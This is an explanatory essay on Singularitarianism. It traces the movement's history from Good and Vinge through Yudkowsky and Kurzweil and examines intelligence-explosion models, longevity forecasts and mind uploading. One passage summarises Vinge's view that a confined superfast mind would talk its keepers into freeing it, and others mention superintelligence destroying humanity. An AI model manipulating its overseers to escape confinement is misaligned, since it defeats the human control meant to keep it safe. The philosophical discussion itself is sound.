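# Singularitarianism: its core claims and what philosophers of technology say against them

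## What is Singularitarianism, and who has called themselves Singularitarians?

Singularitarianism is the belief that technology will soon produce intelligence far beyond the human, that this will transform or endanger humanity, and that people alive today should act on it. The name comes from the technological singularity, a supposed point after which technological change breaks the continuity of human history, usually because minds smarter than today's humans have taken over technological development. A small circle of futurists who argued by email began using the word "Singularitarian" in the 1990s. Their ideas have since spread much further than the name and attracted critics, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who in 2015 summarized the belief as three dogmas.

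Superintelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and generative AI are easily confused. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, while AGI only has to match humans across most intellectual tasks. Generative AI already exists. It consists of models that learn from large amounts of data and produce text, code, images or actions, along with the software agents that companies build on them. These definitions leave open whether generative AI leads to AGI, or AGI to superintelligence.

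Transhumanism is the older and wider view that humans may and should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. In a glossary for the Extropians, a transhumanist group, More (2001) included uploading (transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer) among its technologies. But Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* points out that transhumanism as a philosophy does not commend any particular technology. Singularitarians give priority to greater-than-human intelligence, because they think whoever has it can sort out the rest.

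### From Good to Vinge

The central idea is older than the word. The statistician I. J. Good gave it its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. He reasoned that it could therefore design still better machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He also wrote that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

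In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later quoted the remark. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman minds essential to the singularity. The earliest use in Vinge's sense recorded by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is in his 1983 article for the magazine *Omni*.

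Ten years later, Vinge (1993) wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay that most later believers started from. In it, he told a NASA-sponsored symposium that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He named four ways this might happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He based the forecast mainly on the steady growth of computer hardware. Because AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years, he gave firmer dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

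Vinge's essay is much gloomier than its reputation suggests. He thought prohibition hopeless because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only let somebody else get there first. Confining the machine seemed no better, since a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that set it free. Human extinction was one possible outcome, and perhaps not the most frightening. Vinge also considered that none of this might happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds are right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and no machine mind would ever emerge. Otherwise, people could only choose the starting conditions, and Vinge admitted that the right choice might not be obvious.

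### A word for activists

Mark Plus, a member of the Extropian circle, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. The word was little used until Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist on the same mailing list, asked Plus for it and made it the name of a movement. In *LIST*, which announced a new mailing list to fellow Extropians, Yudkowsky (1999) described the Singularitarians as people interested in bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible". The new list was for practical business only, and its charter excluded ethics, philosophy and the question of whether a given future is desirable in principle. Yudkowsky vetted the members but admitted that he would relax the standard of dedication for "any random millionaire" who might be interested, because the movement had more talent than money.

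Yudkowsky (2000) then made the change of meaning explicit in a manifesto, *The Singularitarian Principles*, dated 1 January 2000 and revised in April 2001. "Singularitarian" had meant someone who thinks a singularity possible or probable, but he now defined it as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". The manifesto lists nine principles. Yudkowsky had first tried to make each of them an absolute test that even a Singularitarian AI would have to pass, but found that only four were still interesting in that form. Those four define the term, and the other five describe what most Singularitarians thought or what Yudkowsky hoped they would think.

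| Principle | Type | What a Singularitarian does, according to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Definitional | Holds some picture of the event, modest or extreme, and lets it shape his or her outlook |
| Activism | Definitional | Works to bring the event about, and does not merely expect it |
| Ultratechnology | Definitional | Treats it as a natural event that people cause by technology |
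| Globalism | Definitional | Wants it for the whole of humanity and is willing to share the common fate |
| Apotheosis | Descriptive | Hopes for endless life and growth for every human being |
| Solidarity | Descriptive | Stands with humanity, whose best chance of survival is to reach the Singularity soon |
| Intelligence | Descriptive | Ranks intelligence above any ideology, Singularitarianism included |
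| Independence | Descriptive | Pursues the goal as a personal one, without leaders or permission |
| Nonsuppression | Descriptive | Does not try to stop other people's technologies, even frightening ones |

Yudkowsky scored degrees of activism, giving 25 per cent for helping when the occasion arises, 50 for looking for occasions, and 80 for planning and creating them. Globalism does not require altruism. Yudkowsky compares Singularitarians to libertarians, who want liberty for everyone, for whatever reason, and would not be libertarians if they wanted it only for themselves. Likewise, a woman who tries to cause a singularity in the hope of becoming the first uploaded mind and leaving everybody else behind is not a Singularitarian.

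Yudkowsky later gave up most of the reasoning behind Solidarity and Nonsuppression. He had argued that someone will eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that it is better to have the superintelligence first because an intelligence can have a conscience. He thought delay would leave those options unchanged while many people now living died of old age, and that the coercion it required would push the work into secret projects run by rogue states or terrorists. He applied this argument even to nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, though he expected it to end in a short planet-wide war. In his view, suppressing technologies was "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires". Readers could reject any of this and remain Singularitarians, because he denied that the principles were articles of faith and claimed no authority over anyone else who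 used the name.

Yudkowsky called himself a Singularitarian, as did Gordon Worley, who edited the movement's *Singularitarian FAQ* and mentioned the AI researcher Ben Goertzel alongside himself. Worley used the activist definition in the FAQ, so a person can think that the Singularity will occur without being a Singularitarian. Worley also reported that the members all expected the Singularity between the time of writing and about 2030, and that most of them agreed that if it had not happened by then, some disaster had probably prevented it.

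The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the most famous person to adopt the label, gave it a much less demanding definition. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which put the event at about 2045, he defined a Singularitarian as someone "who understands the Singularity" and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. This definition doesn't require anyone to act on the Singularity or even to favour it. Kurzweil called one chapter "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". By 2013, according to *Singularitarianism* (steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, 2013), an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, some writers were using the word for anyone who predicts a technological singularity, which is roughly what Plus had originally meant by it. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves the "Elder Singularitarians".

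Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014), an essay on what to call this family of ideas, remarked that few people are willing to call themselves Singularitarians, and preferred "transhumanism". Critics of Singularitarians today are therefore mostly applying the word to people who never chose it. That is not unfair in itself, but it means someone has to check what those people believe.

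### Three ideas under one name

Such a check is hard because "singularity" has at least three meanings. Yudkowsky (2007) gives the clearest account of them, on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had helped to found. Each meaning has a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

The core claim of accelerating change is that new technology speeds up further technological progress, so people who judge the next few decades by the last few will expect too little change. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict when a technology such as AI will arrive. Kurzweil is the chief advocate.

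The event horizon is Vinge's idea. Its core claim is that humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and a future in which they are not will differ in kind from the present. In the strong version, the future after humans are surpassed is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can foresee what a smarter mind will do. For example, to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, one would have to play as well as Deep Blue.

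Another idea is the intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky credited to Good and to himself. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence appears.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster describes the year 2099 by projecting Moore's law, the long-running trend of the number of components on a chip doubling every couple of years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Someone who believes in the event horizon will object that nobody can make such a prediction, while someone who believes in an intelligence explosion will object that the curve is far too slow, since minds running at the speed of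 transistors would by then be doing the research.

People often mix the three ideas. In answer to one question, Worley starts with the quickening pace from language to the printing press to the Internet, moves on to an AI that designs ever faster processors for itself, and ends with a horizon beyond which everything is different. Mixing the ideas hides the fact that evidence against one may not count against another. If chip progress slowed, that would count against Kurzweil's method of dating inventions, but not necessarily against a loop that ran through better software. Getting the date wrong would not refute the idea that minds much smarter than ours would be hard to predict.

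### From full speed to a ban

Yudkowsky's views have changed much more than the definitions have. In the late 1990s he held that a superintelligence would be moral because it was intelligent. Yudkowsky (1998) argued that if something really is the moral thing to do, the minds that come after the Singularity will be bound by the same reasoning, but conceded that if they were not, "we have a REAL problem". In an email exchange of December 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that intelligence would make a superintelligence moral, pointing out that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked.

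This rested on an argument from 1997 that was supposed to show that building superintelligence is right whatever morality turns out to be. Yudkowsky reconstructed it years later, with some pain, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. The argument was that life may have no meaning, in which case every outcome has a utility, or value, of zero. If the probability of this is *p*, the expected utility of any action is *p* × 0, plus (1 − *p*) times its expected utility if life does have meaning. The first term is the same for every action, so only the cases with meaning can affect the choice. Humans have failed for millennia to work out what the meaning is, so on this reasoning they should build something clever enough to find it. If the machine wiped out humanity, either that was the right thing to do, or nothing was and there was no ground for complaint.

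Yudkowsky later found many flaws in this argument. The cancelling step works just as well if every outcome is worth 100, so it isn't specific to meaninglessness. More seriously, the argument assumes that whatever reasoning would compel any mind to act is what humans mean by "right". Without that assumption, there is a third possibility, that a superintelligence does wrong and is not troubled by it. Bostrom's remark about clever, wicked people had already suggested this.

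Yudkowsky and two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Accounts of its first aim differ a little. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official purpose in those years was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2024, MIRI wrote that it had set out to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality, and had turned to making AI safe only around 2003.

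Yudkowsky's own recollections largely reconcile the two. "Friendly" AI meant AI designed to be benevolent, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the goals and mental architecture that such a system would need. At first Yudkowsky saw this as one more item in the plan and no reason to slow down. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates the real break to late 2002, when Yudkowsky realized that the earlier designs, so far as they made sense at all, would have killed everyone. Until then Yudkowsky had thought the Singularity could not go wrong provided humanity lived to see it. The new rule was not to proceed until one positively knows that the ground is safe.

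Two decades of work on the safety problem, now usually called alignment, did not produce that knowledge. In 2023 MIRI made it a priority to persuade governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI by international agreement. Its researchers still believed that such AI was near, and in a poll that autumn their median estimate for AGI was nine years away. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argued that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", every person on Earth will die. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares, MIRI's president, called for an international ban on research towards superintelligence. Singularitarianism thus covers both a programme to build superintelligence as fast as possible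 and a programme to forbid it, and Yudkowsky has led both.

Yudkowsky is still a Singularitarian by Plus's definition or Kurzweil's. Whether he meets the stricter definition of 2000 is less obvious than the book's title suggests. That definition requires someone to think it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology, and to work to that end. MIRI still holds that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. It reported in 2024 that Yudkowsky and Soares want people to enhance human minds first, for instance by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter humans who result. The Principles had always allowed for that route. Yudkowsky has, however, abandoned the hurry to create superintelligence, and with it the principle of Nonsuppression.

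## How is an intelligence explosion supposed to happen?

The arguments for hurrying towards superintelligence and for banning it both go back to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, which he had at least six years before his famous paper. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He expected humans to hand over all the problems of science and technology to the machines. He thought that whether this led to Utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines handled it.

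The 1965 version takes only three sentences. Later writers have split it into steps and defended the ones that Good passed over:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Good thought it more probable than not that this would happen in the twentieth century. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), gave more general reasons to expect it.
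2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at that too. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, need only the narrower claim that AI systems can do the work of AI researchers.
3. The machine can design something better than itself. Good simply asserted this. Chalmers supplied the reason, which is that human designers managed to build the first machine, so a better designer should be able to go beyond it.
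4. The new machine can do the same, and so can its successor. People now call this loop recursive self-improvement. Good left the repetition implicit, and Chalmers turned it into a proof by induction.
5. The improvements come fast enough to count as an explosion. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Yudkowsky in 1996 argued for this from the speed of computers. Bostrom in 2014 used an equation for the growth of intelligence.
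6. Machines leave human intelligence far behind, and people need never invent anything again. When Vinge quoted the passage in 1993, he kept a proviso that later quotations often leave out: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his term for superintelligence, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is then short:

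- There will be AI, before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
- So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualifies every line of his argument with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples could include a nuclear war, a law against the research, or a general lack of interest in it. Chalmers doesn't count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would reduce the argument to the trivial claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. If machines turn out to be unable to design better machines, that counts against the argument itself.

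In his argument for an intelligence explosion, David Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would count as AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Anyone who rejects the second argument has to say what evolution had that engineers lack, such as enormous luck or a history too complicated to repeat. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside whether the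 system understands anything.

To get from AI to AI+, people need to build the first AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since getting better at reproducing does not give people more intelligent children. Neither is brain simulation, because a perfect copy of a person is only as intelligent as the person. But programmers can usually improve a program, and if the first AI comes from machine learning, they can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. An opponent could reply that humans are already at the upper limit of intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had reached that limit just recently.

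### The assumption of proportionality

The explosion comes from the third premise, which depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human makers. If the thesis holds, it can design a system at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its makers could design, and that system can improve on its own design by a further 10 per cent. After *n* generations, intelligence is 1.1ⁿ times the human level, so a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations.

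Now suppose that each gain is only half as large as the one before: 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5. Intelligence keeps rising for ever but never gets more than about 21 per cent above the human level. Every machine in this series improves on its maker, as Good said it would, but there is no explosion. Good's conclusion therefore doesn't follow without something like the proportionality thesis.

Chalmers admits that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but thinks the thesis has some plausibility. Among humans, he says, fairly small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance, so a 10 per cent gain might well lead to a gain of more than 10 per cent at the next step. This is suggestive, but it compares two human designers,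 and the thesis is about a long series of machines for which the easier improvements have already been made.

The thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, not for every possible mind, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Whether it holds also depends on how one measures intelligence. If the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, such as a logarithmic one, so Chalmers has to restrict it to scales that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence".

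Some researchers deny that there is any single thing called intelligence. Chalmers answers them with a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It applies to any ability that brings a proportionate ability to create systems with more of it, as programming might. If people can build a better programmer than themselves, programming ability will explode, and any ability correlated with it will increase too. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for doing science than for being happy. Someone who accepts an explosion in programming could therefore still doubt that it would bring superhuman diplomacy or wisdom.

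Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely reason the argument might fail. People might decide to stop, or AI+ systems might be intelligent enough to see that creating their own successors was not in their interests.

### How a quantity can reach infinity on a fixed date

Chalmers's induction leaves out how long each generation lasts. A hundredfold gain in 49 generations would hardly be an explosion if every generation took a decade. Solomonoff and Yudkowsky had already addressed the timing with what Chalmers calls the speed explosion. In Yudkowsky's version, computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the designers experience time. Once the designers are AI systems running on those computers, they finish the next two years' work in one year, the following two years' work in six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, including the first two. If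 each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within those four years.

The same thing happens in any hyperbolic growth, and it never happens in exponential growth. Let *A* be the quantity that grows. Exponential growth means that *A* rises in proportion to its own size:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*

The doubling time is then the same at every level. An infinite number of doublings would take forever, so *A* is finite on any given date.

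In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, *A* rises in proportion to its square:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*²

When *A* has doubled, it grows four times as fast. The next doubling has only twice as far to go, so it takes half as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, and all of them together take two years. To find the date exactly, divide both sides by *A*² and integrate, which gives

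1/*A* = 1/*A*₀ − *kt*

where *A*₀ is the starting level. The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero when *t* = 1/(*kA*₀). When 1/*A* is zero, *A* is infinite. In exponential growth 1/*A* also shrinks, but it only halves with each doubling and so never gets to zero.

*A* becomes infinite at a finite date if it rises at a rate proportional to any power of *A* above 1, not only its square, as the philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He also finds an intermediate case. If *A* rises at a rate proportional to *A* × log *A*, it eventually overtakes every exponential curve but never becomes infinite.

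Ord's more practical point is about generation time, the time it takes to go round the loop once. If training and testing a new system takes at least a month, at most twelve generations fit into a year, and twelve finite improvements add up to a finite one, however large each is. A true mathematical singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a literal infinity. A hyperbolic curve can describe part of a process well and then stop applying as the process nears a limit. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the world's population grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite by 2026. Thorstad (2024) uses that case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to warn against projecting fast growth indefinitely.

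Thorstad also shows how slow exponential growth can be by comparison. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty, because a thousandfold gain requires about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Twenty years is quick by most historical standards, but it would give governments several election cycles to react. He says this slowness is why most writers on the intelligence explosion assume growth faster than exponential.

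### Bostrom's eighteen months

Bostrom's equation says that the rate of improvement equals the effort that goes into improving a system, divided by the difficulty of improving it. He calls the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance". Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes it as

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

where *I* is intelligence, *O* is effort and *R* is difficulty. By itself this predicts nothing, since everything depends on how *O* and *R* change as *I* rises. If the difficulty stays constant and the machine puts all its intelligence into improving itself, then *O* equals *I* and growth is exponential.

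To get the faster result, Bostrom assumes that people outside the machine at first supply a constant amount of effort, *c*, and that this doubles the machine's intelligence every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of Moore's law and better software combined. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if the work gets easier as the machine gets smarter, so *R* must equal 1/*I*. He further assumes that *R* goes on falling in this way after the machine joins in, and that the machine devotes all its intelligence to the task. Total effort is then *c* + *I*, and the equation becomes

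d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

The clock starts at what Bostrom calls the crossover, when the machine contributes as much effort as everybody else together (*I* = *c*). With *t* in months, the solution is

*I* = *c* × 2^(*t*/18) ÷ (2 − 2^(*t*/18))

After 7.5 months the formula gives 2*c*, so intelligence has doubled. After 18 months the divisor is zero and intelligence is infinite. Bostrom puts the thousandfold gain at 17.9 months, though the formula gives a figure closer to 17.97. Without the machine's own effort, that gain would have taken about ten doublings of 18 months each, or 15 years.

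The result depends almost entirely on the two assumptions about *I*. Effort rises with intelligence while difficulty falls with it, which puts *I*² into the equation and makes the growth hyperbolic. Bostrom offered the calculation only as an illustration, and other assumptions give very different results. Benthall shows that if difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine improves only at a steady rate. Thorstad denies that the effort behind Moore's law was even roughly constant.

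### A workforce that improves itself

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe an intelligence explosion driven by a research workforce rather than a single brilliant machine. In their account, AI systems that can do AI research enlarge the workforce, the larger workforce produces better systems, and those systems enlarge the workforce again. They concentrate on software because a company can use an improved program almost immediately, whereas it usually takes years to get factories ready to make better chips.

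The AI workforce could be enormous from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. This assumes that systems as good as top human researchers will cost no more to run than today's.

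More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because good ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues express the balance like this:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps, and β (beta) measures how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the right-hand side becomes proportional to *A*^(1 + λ − β). Progress accelerates if that exponent is above 1, which means λ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or *r*, so the condition for an explosion is *r* > 1.

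Averaging estimates from three fields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of *A* then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then AI improves more than ten times as fast as at the start. Chan and colleagues present this as a possibility, because shortages of computing power or data could slow the loop, and in two of the three fields the plausible range for *r* extends below 1.

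An infinite series of these doublings would take about 19 months in total. That is close to Bostrom's figure, but the agreement means little because the inputs are so different. Chan and colleagues rule out an infinite number of doublings, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

| Growth | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold gain | When it becomes infinite |
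|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent a year | 35 years | Almost 350 years | Never |
| Doubling every two years | 2 years | 20 years | Never |
| Bostrom's example, outside effort only | 18 months | 15 years | Never |
| Bostrom's example after the crossover | 7.5 months at first, then shrinking | Just under 18 months | At 18 months |
| Chan and colleagues, after full automation | 4.5 months at first, then shrinking | About 18 months | At about 19 months, on paper |

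Ord points out that when *A* measures only how efficiently AI systems run, a model of this kind describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, because the machines become more numerous without becoming cleverer. He thinks such a model may give a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But nobody yet has a good way to include that in the equation.

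### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues for a singularity in another way, starting from the historical record. It treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, the best methods from one stage help create the next, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more money and people, which speeds up progress further. Kurzweil says the result is "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

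Any one method of computing eventually stops improving, but Kurzweil argues that another then takes over and the overall growth curve continues. He counts the integrated circuit, the subject of Moore's law, as the fifth method of computing since the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but computing power to keep growing.

Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed a thousand dollars bought. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He also claims that the rate of progress in technology as a whole doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. This claim is much harder to check, because nobody can measure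 a "year of progress" the way they can measure instructions per second.

Kurzweil's law can operate with human engineers using today's computers to design better ones, without any machine redesigning itself. His entry in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) says that people designed the first computers on paper, whereas later computers worked out many details of the next generation's design. Good's loop begins only later, when technology "takes full control of its own progression". The law could therefore hold for decades before anyone built an ultraintelligent machine.

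Good's argument doesn't depend on a trend and would work just as well if technology had stood still until somebody built the first ultraintelligent machine. Chalmers defends that argument but doubts that hardware trends are much help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because he thinks the main bottleneck is finding the right software.

Kurzweil's Singularity isn't a mathematical one either, since he says that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". He says the break in history appears only to people whose minds cannot keep up. His double exponential is the curve that Ord's *A* × log *A* produces, which grows faster than any ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date.

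### An explosion of many minds

Good, Chalmers and Bostrom mostly write as if one machine, or one line of machines, did the improving. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), members of a research team at Google, accept the idea of an intelligence explosion but reject this picture. They think the idea of a single mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

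They argue partly from history. In their view, every earlier leap in intelligence came more from a new way of combining minds than from individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language let people build on knowledge without having to rediscover it, and writing and bureaucracy then stored that knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, so in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

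Their other evidence comes from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Evans and colleagues report that these models not only think for longer but also produce reasoning that resembles a debate among several points of view, with questions and corrections. The developers had not trained the models to do this, but it increased when the models were rewarded for accuracy alone. When the researchers deliberately strengthened this debate, they found that it accounted for part of the models' advantage on hard problems. They expect the same pattern on a larger scale, among AI agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results, and the billions of people working with them.

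The history shows that intelligence has often grown through groups, but not that it must, and one company still trains and runs a model that debates within itself. An intelligence explosion spread across many minds need not be slower or gentler, either. Chan and colleagues describe an automated workforce of millions, and the growth equations are the same whether *A* belongs to one mind or to a million. Evans and colleagues offer no growth rate of their own. They write that "in a very real sense" the intelligence explosion is already here, which suggests that they use the term more loosely than Bostrom did.

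Their disagreement with the older picture matters most for policy. They argue that policies against a single runaway mind may target a technology that will never exist. They would rather build institutions in which AI systems and humans hold defined roles and check one another, as judges, lawyers and juries do in a court. For example, a labour ministry's AI system might audit the one a company uses for hiring. Such checks work only while no group of agents gets so far ahead that the others cannot follow what it does, and that depends on how quickly AI improves AI.

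## Is the promise of transcendence a religious one?

The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't establish what would happen to people afterwards, and Good himself thought it might end in Utopia or in extermination. Many Singularitarians have hoped for an end to ageing and death, and for minds that can keep growing for ever. That hope is a large part of why critics call Singularitarianism a religion.

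### Endless life, with dates

Yudkowsky called this hope Apotheosis, which means elevation to the rank of a god. In the Principles of 2000, he described it as "the prospect of endless growth for every human being". He meant growth in intelligence, strength of personality and lifespan, and he expected it to end poverty, torture and every other human misery. But he also wrote that it "can never be a promise". He could imagine many futures that ruled it out, most commonly because superintelligences had no particular reason to be fond of humans and broke them up for their atoms. He thought humanity might choose a Singularity even then, because dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age.

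Kurzweil is much more definite. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he says that AI will help medicine to solve ageing within five to ten years. He says people who look after their health will reach "longevity escape velocity" between 2029 and 2035, the point at which medical progress adds a full year to their remaining life for each year that passes. In Next Big Idea Club's newsletter, he says that by 2045 people will reach the Singularity and expand their intelligence a millionfold. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), he thinks the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born.

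Even a complete cure for ageing would not make anyone immortal, because people could still die in accidents, and nearly everyone eventually would. Kurzweil says a cure would mean that the risk of dying no longer rises with age. If that risk stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly that of a young adult in the United States, people would live another 1,000 years on average. But half of them would die within 700 years, and only about 37 per cent would survive the full 1,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

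Uploading is supposed to protect people from fatal accidents. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher, collects the claims made for it in *Software Immortals* (2012). Kurzweil expects engineers to scan a brain, extract the person's "mind file" and run it on a computer. The resulting "software-based humans" would live on the Web and project bodies whenever they wanted them. The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed keeping backup copies: "With enough widely dispersed copies, your permanent death would be highly unlikely."

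Kurzweil's forecasts about computers have held up better than his forecasts about the human body. He told the radio programme Science Friday that in 1999 he had predicted AGI by 2029, along with a machine that could pass the Turing test by conversing as a human would. He has kept to that date. In a podcast covered in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he thought Elon Musk's date of 2026 was slightly too early and suggested that people might be convinced in 2027 or 2028. But in 2009 he claimed that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty. The science writer Adam Becker remarks in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) that this doesn't seem to have worked out. In 2024, at 76, Kurzweil was promising longevity escape velocity by 2029.

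In *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, Kurzweil's admirer Peter Diamandis credits him with 86 per cent accuracy, the mark Kurzweil gave himself in 2010 for his predictions about 2009. Even if that mark were fair, it would be weak evidence for his predictions about ageing, because a forecaster can be right about the price of computing and wrong about how much computing helps with biology.

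### Would the upload be you?

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) splits the question of whether a person would survive uploading into whether the upload would be conscious and, if so, whether it would be the same person as the original.

Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a brain neuron by neuron with circuits that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so the patient's behaviour never changes. If the finished machine is not conscious, then consciousness must have vanished at a single step or faded over many. A sudden loss would mean that the person's entire experience had depended on one tiny component. Fading would leave somebody who perhaps sees only in black and white but swears that the colours are as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would stay throughout.

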